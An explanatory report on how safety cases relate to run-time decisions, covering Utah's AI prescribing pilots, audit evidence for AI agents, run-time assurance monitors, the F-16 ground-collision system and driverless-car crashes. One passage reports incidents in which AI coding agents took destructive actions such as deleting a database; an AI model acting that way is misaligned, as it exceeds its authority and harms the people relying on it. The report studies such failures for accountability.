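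Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's treatment recommendations. This figure helps a regulator decide whether to allow a pilot. But clinicians may have disagreed with nearly 4 in every 100 recommendations, and a patient can't tell from the figure whether theirs would be one of them. Some of these disagreements may not be errors, since two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams.

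Reviewing a prescription before the patient uses it protects that patient, and a doctor who reviews it the next day can still telephone them. When doctors review a random 10% of prescriptions, any particular mistake has a 90% chance of not being in the sample, although the office also requires a review after any reported harm. The sample is mainly useful as evidence about the system. If 10 of a month's 1,000 prescriptions were wrong, a random sample of 100 would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of them.

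This is easier to accept for acne creams than for most drugs. The pilot excludes severe acne and all oral medicines, and the office says it is less willing to test a use of AI when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows how an average can mislead a regulator. The original agreement allowed the company to seek lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, so 240 renewals of blood pressure tablets and 10 of antidepressants could have counted towards lighter supervision for both. The office has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines needs its own 250. This is a clear improvement, but 250 renewals without a mistake would rule out only an error rate above about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

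In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the regulators' task as judging whether a company can use AI safely enough to receive temporary relief from the rules. The regulators leave decisions on individual cases that are complex or contain conflicting information to a physician.

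The office is less clear about who approves a renewal. It describes every renewal as signed and approved by a doctor, "either directly or through the protocol" that doctors set for the system. The doctor whose name is on the prescription is accountable in both cases, but only a doctor who approves the renewal directly has looked at that patient's details. A doctor who approves it through the protocol has approved a way of handling thousands of patients, and may never have heard of this one.

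### Evidence about a single decision

If a patient is harmed, an investigator will want to know why the system made that particular decision. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, draws a distinction between this question and the subject of an assurance case. Assurance cases work "at the system-property level", while his benchmark tests for evidence "one layer deeper", about a single decision. It concerns AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by using other software, and it groups the questions an investigator might ask into eight kinds:

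- Who acted?
- On whose authority?
- What action did someone request, and what did the agent do?
- Which rule or policy applied?
- What information was the decision based on?
- Which data, files or other resources did the agent use or change?
- Which versions of the model, instructions and tools were running?
- How well can anyone verify the answers?

For the pump, a log entry reading "infusion stopped, 03:12" would give an investigator only part of the answer to one of these questions. The investigator would also need to know whether the nurse or the software stopped the infusion, what the flow sensor was reading and which version of the drug library was loaded.

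In a companion paper, *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026), Solozobov examined three incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which AI coding agents took destructive actions, such as deleting a database. Each incident left a record of what the agent had done, but no single record showed what had authorised it. The underlying mistake, which he calls the "container fallacy", is to assume that a log must contain the answer to an investigator's question because the log exists.

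His benchmark measures how often simple checks make this mistake. It contains 64 invented cases, and he removed or confused some of the evidence in 56 of them. One check accepted any case with a trace of the agent's activity. It accepted 56 cases, 48 of them wrongly, so it was wrong in 75% of all 64. Another check looked for ledger entries, such as signed records, and was wrong in 50% of the cases. Two stricter checks accepted only the eight complete cases.

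These percentages don't show how often real logs are inadequate. Because Solozobov made seven-eighths of the cases incomplete, a check that accepted everything would have been wrong 87.5% of the time. He also wrote the rules that determined the correct answers. His own scoring program did not wrongly accept any cases, but was right about only 56% of the individual pieces of evidence. Whatever the exact percentages, the benchmark shows that a plausible-looking record can lack the evidence for a particular decision.

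*DNative-Twin* (2026) identifies a similar gap in AI agents' records, which often don't connect what an agent observed, how it acted and what authorised the action. In one example, a purchasing agent reads a warning about a supplier, applies the purchasing policy, checks the budget and sends a recommendation to a manager. An investigator must be able to link these steps to work out why the agent made that recommendation.

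Solozobov's method works on stored records after the event, so it could not help the nurse decide at three in the morning. A complete record also doesn't make a decision right, since the nurse could document every reading and still stop an infusion that should have continued. But she or the pump needs the same flow reading and drug limit at the time that an investigator needs later, and the safety case contains neither.

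### Writing the decision into the case

A defender of safety cases could reply that engineers can make many of these decisions in advance and write them into the case as rules. British nuclear operators already do this when they derive operating limits from their safety cases. The pump's manufacturer could include the calculation above, show that for opioids a missed fault is far more than 101 times as harmful as a needless stop, and give the nurse the rule "Stop the infusion whenever the flow check sounds an alarm," which would settle her decision.

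Utah has adopted rules of this kind. Nolla Health's system must refuse or refer to a doctor any patient who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or whose acne scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes such exclusions into each agreement so that they are not "left to anyone's judgment in the moment". If a patient suffers serious harm, the company must report it within 24 hours, and doctors go back to reviewing every prescription.

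This reply answers some of the earlier objections. Software can apply a rule in milliseconds, so it doesn't matter that the review took months. Engineers with time to compare the harms carefully will often choose better than a tired nurse with an alarm sounding. When a rule is clear and fits the situation, the safety case has determined what to do.

But a person or system still has to determine whether the rule applies. A rule about patients under 18 works only if the system has the patient's real age. The severity limit is harder to apply, because the system itself assesses the acne, using photographs and other information. If it mistakes severe acne for mild acne, the rule won't stop it. Utah requires a pilot to show that its system has missed none of these exclusions across hundreds of cases before the pilot can move to lighter review. That result is further evidence about the system,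 but the system must still score the next patient's acne correctly.

A rule can also be right in general and wrong for a particular event. Under the pump's rule, nurses would stop 101 normal infusions for every faulty one. A nurse who has just seen a visitor lean on the tube has good reason to think the alarm is false, but she would still have to stop the drug. The manufacturer could let her override the rule, which would return the decision to her, or add an exception for tubes that someone has leaned on. But engineers can write exceptions only for circumstances they foresee, and the exceptions can conflict. A rule to stop on every alarm and a rule never to interrupt a certain drug for more than two minutes cannot both be followed if the nurse is ten minutes away.

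The rule doesn't follow from the top claim either. Two manufacturers could show that their pumps deliver a dangerous overdose in no more than one infusion in 10,000. One pump might stop on an alarm, while the other keeps running and calls a nurse. The claim would be true of both, so each manufacturer has to justify its rule separately.

Even software that re-evaluates an assurance case during operation need not decide what the system does. In the method described in *ACCESS* (2024), the software reports whether the case is still valid but "shall not take control of the system". Something else has to make decisions such as whether to stop a pump based on its flow sensor reading.

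## What makes the decision at run time, and how does the safety case justify it?

Engineers usually argue the safety case once and leave the response to each event to a mechanism that the case covers. The mechanism can be as simple as an infusion clamp or as elaborate as an autopilot that takes control of a fighter aircraft from its pilot. The engineers have to show that the mechanism will respond well enough across all the infusions or flights in which it is used.

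### Interlocks, alarms and people

An interlock makes a dangerous action impossible unless some condition holds. The infusion pump's clamp is one, because the tube cannot leave the mechanism until the clamp has shut it. Software that allows reverse thrust only when an aircraft's wheels are on the ground is another. Interlocks need no judgement at run time, which keeps the safety argument for them short. But if a faulty sensor fails to detect that the wheels are down, the software blocks reverse thrust when the pilot needs it.

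An alarm leaves the decision to a person, so the safety case has to cover that person too. The pump's case did this with claims about what nurses can hear and how fast they arrive. Frequent false alarms undermine those claims. In *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) identify excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of the ground-collision warning systems military pilots then used, because pilots quickly learned to "tune out".

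Human operators can notice things the system has no sensor for, such as a visitor leaning on the tube. But they are slow, so they suit decisions that can take minutes.

A driverless vehicle also has to check that it is still inside its operational design domain. Limits such as speed or position on a map are easy to check, but the software has to infer others, such as the state of the road surface, from camera images. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe a German design for a cargo drone with a geofence, a virtual boundary around the area where it may fly. If the drone crosses the boundary, an onboard system ends the flight to keep it away from populated areas.

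Ending the flight is a fallback, the simpler or safer behaviour a system switches to when a monitor finds a problem. Unlike a factory press, an aircraft cannot just stop in mid-air. Some driverless cars have caused further harm or disruption with fallbacks that their designers considered safe.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture lets developers use software that they cannot fully verify, such as a neural network that flies a drone more efficiently than a conventional autopilot. Nagarajan and colleagues trace it to a 1998 conference paper and a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, who called the idea "using simplicity to control complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation for a committee that Sha chaired, describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

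The architecture has four parts:

- The complex controller is normally in charge. It performs well, but nobody can verify it fully.
- The simple controller performs less well, but engineers can verify that it keeps the system safe.
- The monitor repeatedly checks the state of the system.
- The switching rule determines when the simple controller takes over and when the complex one gets control back.

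For example, a neural network might steer a parcel drone that must stay inside a geofence, while the simple controller can only brake to a hover. The monitor must switch to the simple controller while braking can still keep the drone inside the fence, so it has to check whether braking now would work, which is a stricter test than whether the drone is inside. If the switch came only at the boundary, the drone would cross it while slowing down. Even 40 metres inside, a fast drone may already be certain to leave.

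Suppose that the drone is flying straight at the boundary at 20 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The monitor takes up to 0.3 seconds to detect the problem, and switching controllers takes another 0.2. With speed v, total delay T and braking rate a, the drone needs a margin of

v × T + v² / (2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres

This assumes that the speed stays constant during the half-second delay, but a faulty network might be accelerating the drone towards the boundary. If the drone can accelerate at 4 metres per second squared, it could travel 10.5 metres before the brakes come on and would then be moving at 22 metres per second. It would need another 60.5 metres to stop, for a total of 71 metres. If its measured position can be wrong by 5 metres, the margin becomes 76 metres.

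The margin grows quickly with speed. At 30 metres per second, the formula gives 127.5 metres even without the acceleration or the position error. The designers can set one margin for the fastest permitted flight, which prevents the network from using a lot of airspace, or have the monitor recalculate the margin continuously, which makes the monitor more complicated and harder to verify.

They also need a rule for handing control back. If the network regained control the moment the drone was 76 metres inside the boundary, it might head straight out again, and the two controllers would keep alternating, which engineers call chattering. One solution is to wait until the drone is, say, 100 metres inside before returning control to the network.

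### The aircraft standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets requirements for applying this idea to aircraft, mainly unmanned ones. Its term for the method is run-time assurance. The complex function can be anything its developers did not build to the usual aviation standards, such as a machine-learning program or a part from the car industry.

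In the standard's terms, the geofence is a "predefined bound", and any violation of it is a failure of the protection system. The line 76 metres inside it is the "trigger threshold", and the strip between the two is the recovery region. The designer has to quantify every delay from the sensor's reading to the end of the recovery, and should set the threshold so that false alarms stay acceptably rare. Another component, the input manager, checks data before the monitor uses them and would, for example, reject a compass reading of 400 degrees.

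The protection covers only conditions where a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. If the drone's monitor works in winds of up to 20 metres per second but its brakes can hold a hover in winds of up to 12, the drone is protected only up to 12. The standard requires designers to work out what these conditions are and keep the system within them.

Run-time assurance, which ASTM presents as an alternative to design-time assurance, moves most of the design-time work to other components. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. If a guidance failure could be catastrophic, these three parts must meet the most demanding level, but the neural network does not have to. This is a good exchange when the three parts are simple. A developer can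 also improve the network after approval with few changes to the certification. ASTM warns designers not to use the method to make up for a badly designed complex function.

### The F-16's automatic recovery

The standard's first worked example is a ground collision avoidance system like the one on US Air Force F-16s. In this example, the pilot takes the place of the neural network. Pilots hold licences, but they can still become disoriented or lose consciousness. According to Air Force figures cited in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Warnings had not solved the problem. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) points out that warning systems are prone to false alarms, that an unconscious pilot cannot respond, and that a conscious one may misread the warning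 or fly the wrong manoeuvre.

The automatic system uses a stored map of terrain heights. Skoog describes the steps in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*. The computer scans the map around the aircraft's path, divides the area into distance bands and keeps the highest point in each to make a simple profile of the ground ahead. It also predicts the aircraft's path in a recovery: a short delay, a roll to level wings, a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a straight climb. The pilot keeps control while that path clears the profile with time to spare. At the last moment when the recovery would still work, the autopilot takes over and flies it, then returns control to the pilot.

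Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His aircraft fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. With less than four seconds left, the aircraft rolled upright and climbed. The instructor could not tell whether the student or the system had saved it until they watched the cockpit display recording.

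The designers' first principle was that the system must do no harm, so it acts only when there is reasonable certainty that the manoeuvre will not make matters worse. The second was that it must not get in the pilot's way, and the third was that it should prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention third makes sense because pilots can switch the system off.

The designers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort threshold, to find out what they would tolerate. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. An automatic recovery that started before the comfort threshold would be a nuisance, and one that started too late would let the aircraft hit the ground. The interval between these two limits is the "nuisance budget", and it has to allow for errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the autopilot.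 The recovery has to be abrupt because a gentler pull-up would have to start earlier, which would use up some of the interval.

Earlier designers set the limit as a height, but a limit in seconds works better because no single height suits every rate of descent. In 1.5 seconds, an aircraft descending at 200 metres per second loses 300 metres, while one descending at 20 metres per second loses 30. The test crews began with recoveries that left at least four seconds to spare and reduced that margin to no less than 1.5 seconds.

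Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did most to earn their trust. The pilots also liked two arrows on the cockpit display that converge as a recovery approaches. But the arrows could make flying more dangerous if pilots used them to judge how much closer to the ground they could go, or if they came to believe the system would always save them.

According to Shapiro, the Air Force's tests covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the tests resembled real emergencies, the earlier formula for failure-free tests supports a failure rate below about 1 in 560 recoveries, at 95% confidence. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force had predicted it would save 10 lives over the fleet's remaining service. The US Navy is about to put the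 system on its Super Hornet and Growler aircraft, according to Aviation Week.

This is unusually direct evidence that a safety mechanism works, because a recording can show that the pilot was unconscious and the autopilot pulled up. But the number of saves does not give a success rate, because it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and unnecessary recoveries. The often-quoted 98% figure is a design estimate of the share of past crashes the system could have prevented.

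### The argument for a monitor

A safety case that relies on a monitor has to show that the monitor and its fallback work as a pair. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments for Britain's defence research laboratory, including one for a safety monitor in an autonomous system with machine-learning parts. For the imaginary parcel drone, the argument might look like this:

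- Goal 1: The drone leaves its permitted area on no more than 1 flight in 100,000.
  - Context: maximum speed of 20 metres per second; winds of up to 12 metres per second
  - Goal 2: The monitor measures what determines whether the drone can still stop.
    - Solution: analysis of stopping distances
  - Goal 3: The monitor detects enough of the dangerous approaches to the boundary.
    - Solution: simulated and real approaches at many speeds and angles
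  - Goal 4: The brakes come on in time and stop the drone inside the boundary.
    - Solution: measurements of the longest delays
    - Solution: braking trials in the strongest permitted wind
  - Goal 5: A fault that misleads the network does not also disable the monitor or the brakes.
    - Solution: analysis of shared sensors, power supplies and software

Goal 2 would fail if the monitor measured only the distance to the boundary, because the distance needed to stop depends on speed. For Goal 3, "enough" depends on how often the network makes a mistake. If the network steers toward the boundary on 1 flight in 1,000, the monitor and brakes together can fail on no more than 1 in 100 of those flights. Goal 4 needs the longest possible delay, because an average of half a second could include some delays of two seconds.

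Goal 5 is usually the hardest to support. Suppose that the monitor and brakes do much better than they need to and fail only once in 1,000 times. If their failures are independent of the network's, the drone escapes on one flight in a million. Now suppose that 1% of the network's mistakes come from a wrong satellite position, and that the monitor uses the same position. It would miss all of those, and the probability of an escape would be

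0.001 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000011

or about 1 in 91,000. A design that seemed ten times better than its target now narrowly misses it, because of a fault behind only 1 in 100 of the network's mistakes. Testing the monitor by itself would not reveal this if the testers always gave it the correct position.

In an F-16, a hard turn can drain the blood from the pilot's brain without affecting the computer's map. This separation is harder to achieve when the safety system must be independent of another machine. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, propose a way to certify a similar system for light aircraft, where it would fly the recovery through the existing autopilot. They want the system and the autopilot to be functionally independent, and they want controls on the terrain database because a badly managed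 map could undermine the whole system.

The safety case also has to justify the harm from unnecessary interventions. A drone that brakes for no reason may lose only a little time, but an unexpected 5 g pull-up could endanger aircraft flying in close formation.

### Choosing what to monitor

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, propose using the safety case to decide what to monitor, whereas engineers often monitor whatever the system already measures or rely on their own judgement. Before deployment, engineers would go through the safety case's claims, evidence and assumptions and ask what could happen in service to defeat each one. For each possibility, they would define what to monitor, how to measure it and what value should trigger a response.

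In their example, the safety case of a driverless car claims that its object detection meets a safety requirement. This claim would be in doubt if the detection worked worse on real roads than in tests, so the engineers monitor how many pedestrians it misses per 1,000 miles across the whole fleet. The trigger is a rate more than 10% above the rate in tests. The detection had comfortably beaten the requirement in tests, so a 10% rise would still be within it and the company would have time to investigate.

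After a trigger, people assess which claims it affects. They may find that other sensors made up for the misses. If not, the company may have to lower the cars' speed, keep them out of certain conditions or take them off the road. It may also have to change the safety argument.

This method gives every monitor a reason and lets a reviewer look for claims that have no monitor. But the example is a simplified illustration, and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy left trials by independent engineers to future work. Their pedestrian monitor would also be difficult to build, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian cannot count the miss. Someone has to find it later, perhaps by comparing the camera's output with another sensor's.

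The trigger would also need to use data from enough miles that chance alone would be unlikely to set it off. If the tests had shown 10 misses per 1,000 miles, the count would exceed 11 by chance in about 30% of 1,000-mile periods. Over a million miles, a 10% rise would almost certainly mean that the miss rate had increased.

A fleet-wide count cannot protect a pedestrian whom a car is failing to detect now. The same method also produces monitors that could act immediately, such as a check that the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, still works. A safety case needs both kinds of monitor, and a reviewer should check that it does not rely on a slow monitor, such as a fleet-wide count, to protect against a sudden hazard.

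### What monitors miss

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method can only find challenges to claims that are in the argument. If nobody has identified a hazard, there is no claim about it to challenge and no reason to fit a sensor. The Nimrod's safety case missed the route that overflowing fuel took into the dry bay, so nobody could have derived a monitor for that route from the safety case.

Some known hazards involve conditions that no sensor measures. If a nurse hangs the wrong drug on the infusion pump, the flow sensor will still read normal. The F-16 system predicts collisions from a stored map, so a new radio mast missing from the map would not trigger a recovery.

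Designers can reduce both problems by monitoring something closer to the harm. A device that tracks the patient's breathing can detect an opioid overdose whether the cause is a pump fault, the wrong drug or something nobody has thought of. The F-16 system reacts when the aircraft gets too close to the ground, whatever has happened to the pilot. But such monitors leave less time to act. By the time the patient's breathing slows, the drug is already in the bloodstream, and stopping the pump may not be enough.

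## What do driverless-car incidents show about the gap between design and operation?

Uber's test cars in Arizona drove themselves but relied on an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and brake for anything the software missed. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

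### Uber in Tempe

Uber's software predicted where an object was going by classifying it, then combining a typical goal for that class, such as continuing along the lane, with the object's earlier positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded those positions. It labelled unidentified objects "other" and treated them as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
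|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 to 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
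| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane; too late to steer around it |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The woman's successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but the software repeatedly discarded them. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

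The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but she got no alert when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

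The software also limited how quickly braking could increase, which made late braking even weaker. It could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but could increase the braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. It would therefore have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking, which was longer than the time left. Uber later removed the delay and raised the limit on the rate of increase from 5 to 20, which cuts the 1.4 seconds to 0.35. By a rough calculation, the two changes together would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to less than 25 mph.

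The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to avoid the collision.

Uber had no formal safety plan, no safety division and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. No safety case for the test cars is public, and nothing in the NTSB's findings suggests that one existed.

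In practice, the company assumed that the operator would pay attention. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In autumn 2017, after a new tablet made it easier for one person to record unusual events, it had also removed the second operator from each car, which let it put more test cars on the road. Like the braking delay, both decisions had practical reasons, but together they left the car dependent on one person's attention.

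Uber already had evidence against that assumption. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it checked cabin videos only occasionally, yet found 18 operators breaking its rules on phones. It also trained operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, so it knew about this hazard even though its software did not account for it. Nobody had to write a safety case, which would have needed a claim such as "The operator notices a pedestrian whom the software has misjudged and brakes in time." A reviewer who asked for evidence of that claim could have found the 18 violations.

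The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency. Automation complacency is people's tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. Human monitors therefore become less dependable as the software seems more trustworthy.

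Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph and two people in each car. Cameras now checked whether the driver was watching the road. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for people crossing anywhere. The Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

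### What the companies published

In July 2019, sixteen months after the crash, Uber published what Quartz described as the industry's first "safety case" and invited other companies to use it. The document was a framework of claims that a driverless-car company should be able to support, not a finished case with evidence that Uber's own cars were safe.

In a message to an engineers' mailing list, *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, Martyn Thomas (2019) objected that Uber had published goals without addressing "how safe is safe enough?" or what evidence would be sufficient. Bruce Hunter (2019) welcomed the publication in his reply and thought goals alone were reasonable for a first layer, but said the framework lacked the strategies and context that would connect the goals to an argument. On the goal of sending security updates to cars quickly, he warned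 that an update could threaten safety as much as the intrusion it was meant to prevent.

Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, has also published a framework. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Aurora adapts its claims to the vehicle, where it drives and whether an operator is behind the wheel. This is useful because the company should review any claim that depends on an operator when it removes the operator. Outsiders who see only the claims can check whether a subject is missing, but they can't judge the quality of the evidence.

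### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so the software had to decide what to do after a collision. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the Cruise car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before the human driver hit her.

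The Cruise car could not have predicted that the pedestrian would land in front of it. It slowed slightly a fraction of a second before hitting her, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped. The software then misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision and began to pull over, which was its planned response to a side collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car moved at 7.7 mph with the woman underneath it.

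Exponent found no fault with the sensors. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the final stop, and the software briefly detected her legs, but it did not classify or track her. It also misjudged the car's location and failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. The manoeuvre therefore offered much less benefit than the software's data suggested.

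Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a second crash, block an ambulance or leave its passengers stranded among moving vehicles. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping in the lane leads to another crash after 100 of every 10,000 side collisions, and that someone is trapped under the car in only one of the 10,000. A designer who had to choose one response for all 10,000 might reasonably have the car pull over.

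The car's software had just tracked a pedestrian being thrown towards it, then lost her at about the moment of impact. That made it far more likely than in an average collision that somebody was underneath. Staying still would have been right even if the software could not locate her, because dragging a person does far more harm than blocking a lane for a few minutes.

The fallback depended on the software having correctly identified the kind of collision, which it had not. The parcel drone's monitor and brakes had a similar weakness when both the network and the monitor relied on a wrong satellite position. A safety case for the pull-over would need evidence that the car can both reach the kerb and detect when moving is dangerous. It should also require the car to stay put when it cannot rule out that someone is trapped.

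Cruise has not published a complete safety case for its cars, so outsiders cannot see how the company justified the manoeuvre or whether it had considered that a person might be under the car. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise initially told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but did not disclose that it had then dragged her.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because of this omission, as Cruise acknowledged in a statement. Cruise's chief executive resigned. In November, Cruise recalled its software to change how the cars responded after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business at the end of 2024.

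### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo has a much longer driving record than Uber or Cruise had. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA. That September, a television station in Atlanta broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus.

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off, and other drivers must generally stop and wait. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, reasoning that with so many miles driven, the incident in Atlanta was probably not the first.

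Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which companies notify the regulator of a defect. Its software had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. The rule had caused no trouble of this kind until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on past the extended stop arm to get out of the way.

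The prediction software and the courtesy rule each had a sensible purpose, but the way they worked together caused the defect. A safety case that treated them as separate modules could have had good evidence for each and still missed the problem. Hunter's warning about updates also applies, since Waymo's cars had received the defect in an update.

The company's response took about two months:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
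|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo installs the new release widely |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then passes it, in the first known case |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
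| 2 December | Its safety board decides on a formal recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo linked the defect to 12 traffic citations but no collisions. It said the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations. By January 2026 it had counted 24, including one on 12 January, as Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

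The incident on 12 January had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty car that correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

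The recall had changed a rule in the software, but that change could not prevent a person from giving a wrong answer. As in Tempe, a human was the fallback for uncertain software, though here it was a worker in another state who had been asked a yes-or-no question. Waymo could reduce the risk by making the car wait whenever either its sensors or the worker indicated an active stop signal. The car would sometimes wait needlessly, but blocking a lane behind an empty bus does much less harm than passing a bus as children cross.

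On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the Austin incidents. Separately, California ordered Waymo off its freeways that month after problems in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

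NHTSA's finding shows that the problem continued after Waymo had described it as fixed, but it does not prove that the update failed to help. The defective release was in wide use for only about two months before the correction. The period since then has been much longer, and schools and regulators have been watching more closely. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that outsiders can't compare the rates because the total number of incidents is hidden in the public filing. It also reports Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March.

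### A good average with a bad exception

Waymo says that its cars have one-twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers do, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). This can be true despite the school bus violations, for two reasons.

First, the statistic counts injuries. None of the violations that Waymo linked to the defect caused a collision, so they did not change the injury rate, and a hundred more like them would not have changed it either. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that passing a school bus is harmless. By the earlier formula for failure-free tests, 24 passes without a collision rule out only a collision risk above about 12% per pass, at 95% confidence.

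The second is that stopped school buses make up a small share of driving. Suppose that human drivers injure pedestrians at the same rate everywhere, and that Waymo's cars do so at one-twelfth of that rate on 999 miles out of 1,000. On the remaining mile, near stopped school buses, suppose that they are ten times worse than humans. These figures are invented, but they give an overall rate, compared with human drivers, of

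0.999 × (1/12) + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.093

The cars would still have nearly eleven times fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall. A regulator who looked only at that figure would see an excellent record and miss that the cars were much more dangerous than human-driven cars at school bus stops.

Many human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on 12 January had human drivers, so Waymo could be right that its cars break this law less often than people do. But the UN regulations compare an automated car with a competent and careful driver, who would wait until the stop arm was retracted. A car that copied the other traffic that morning would not meet this standard.

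Waymo uses safety cases, and in 2023 it described its method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. The top claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The company sorts hazards by whether they come from the system's design, its driving behaviour or its operation in service. It has not published the complete case or its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the case contained a claim about school buses or, if it did, what tests supported that claim.

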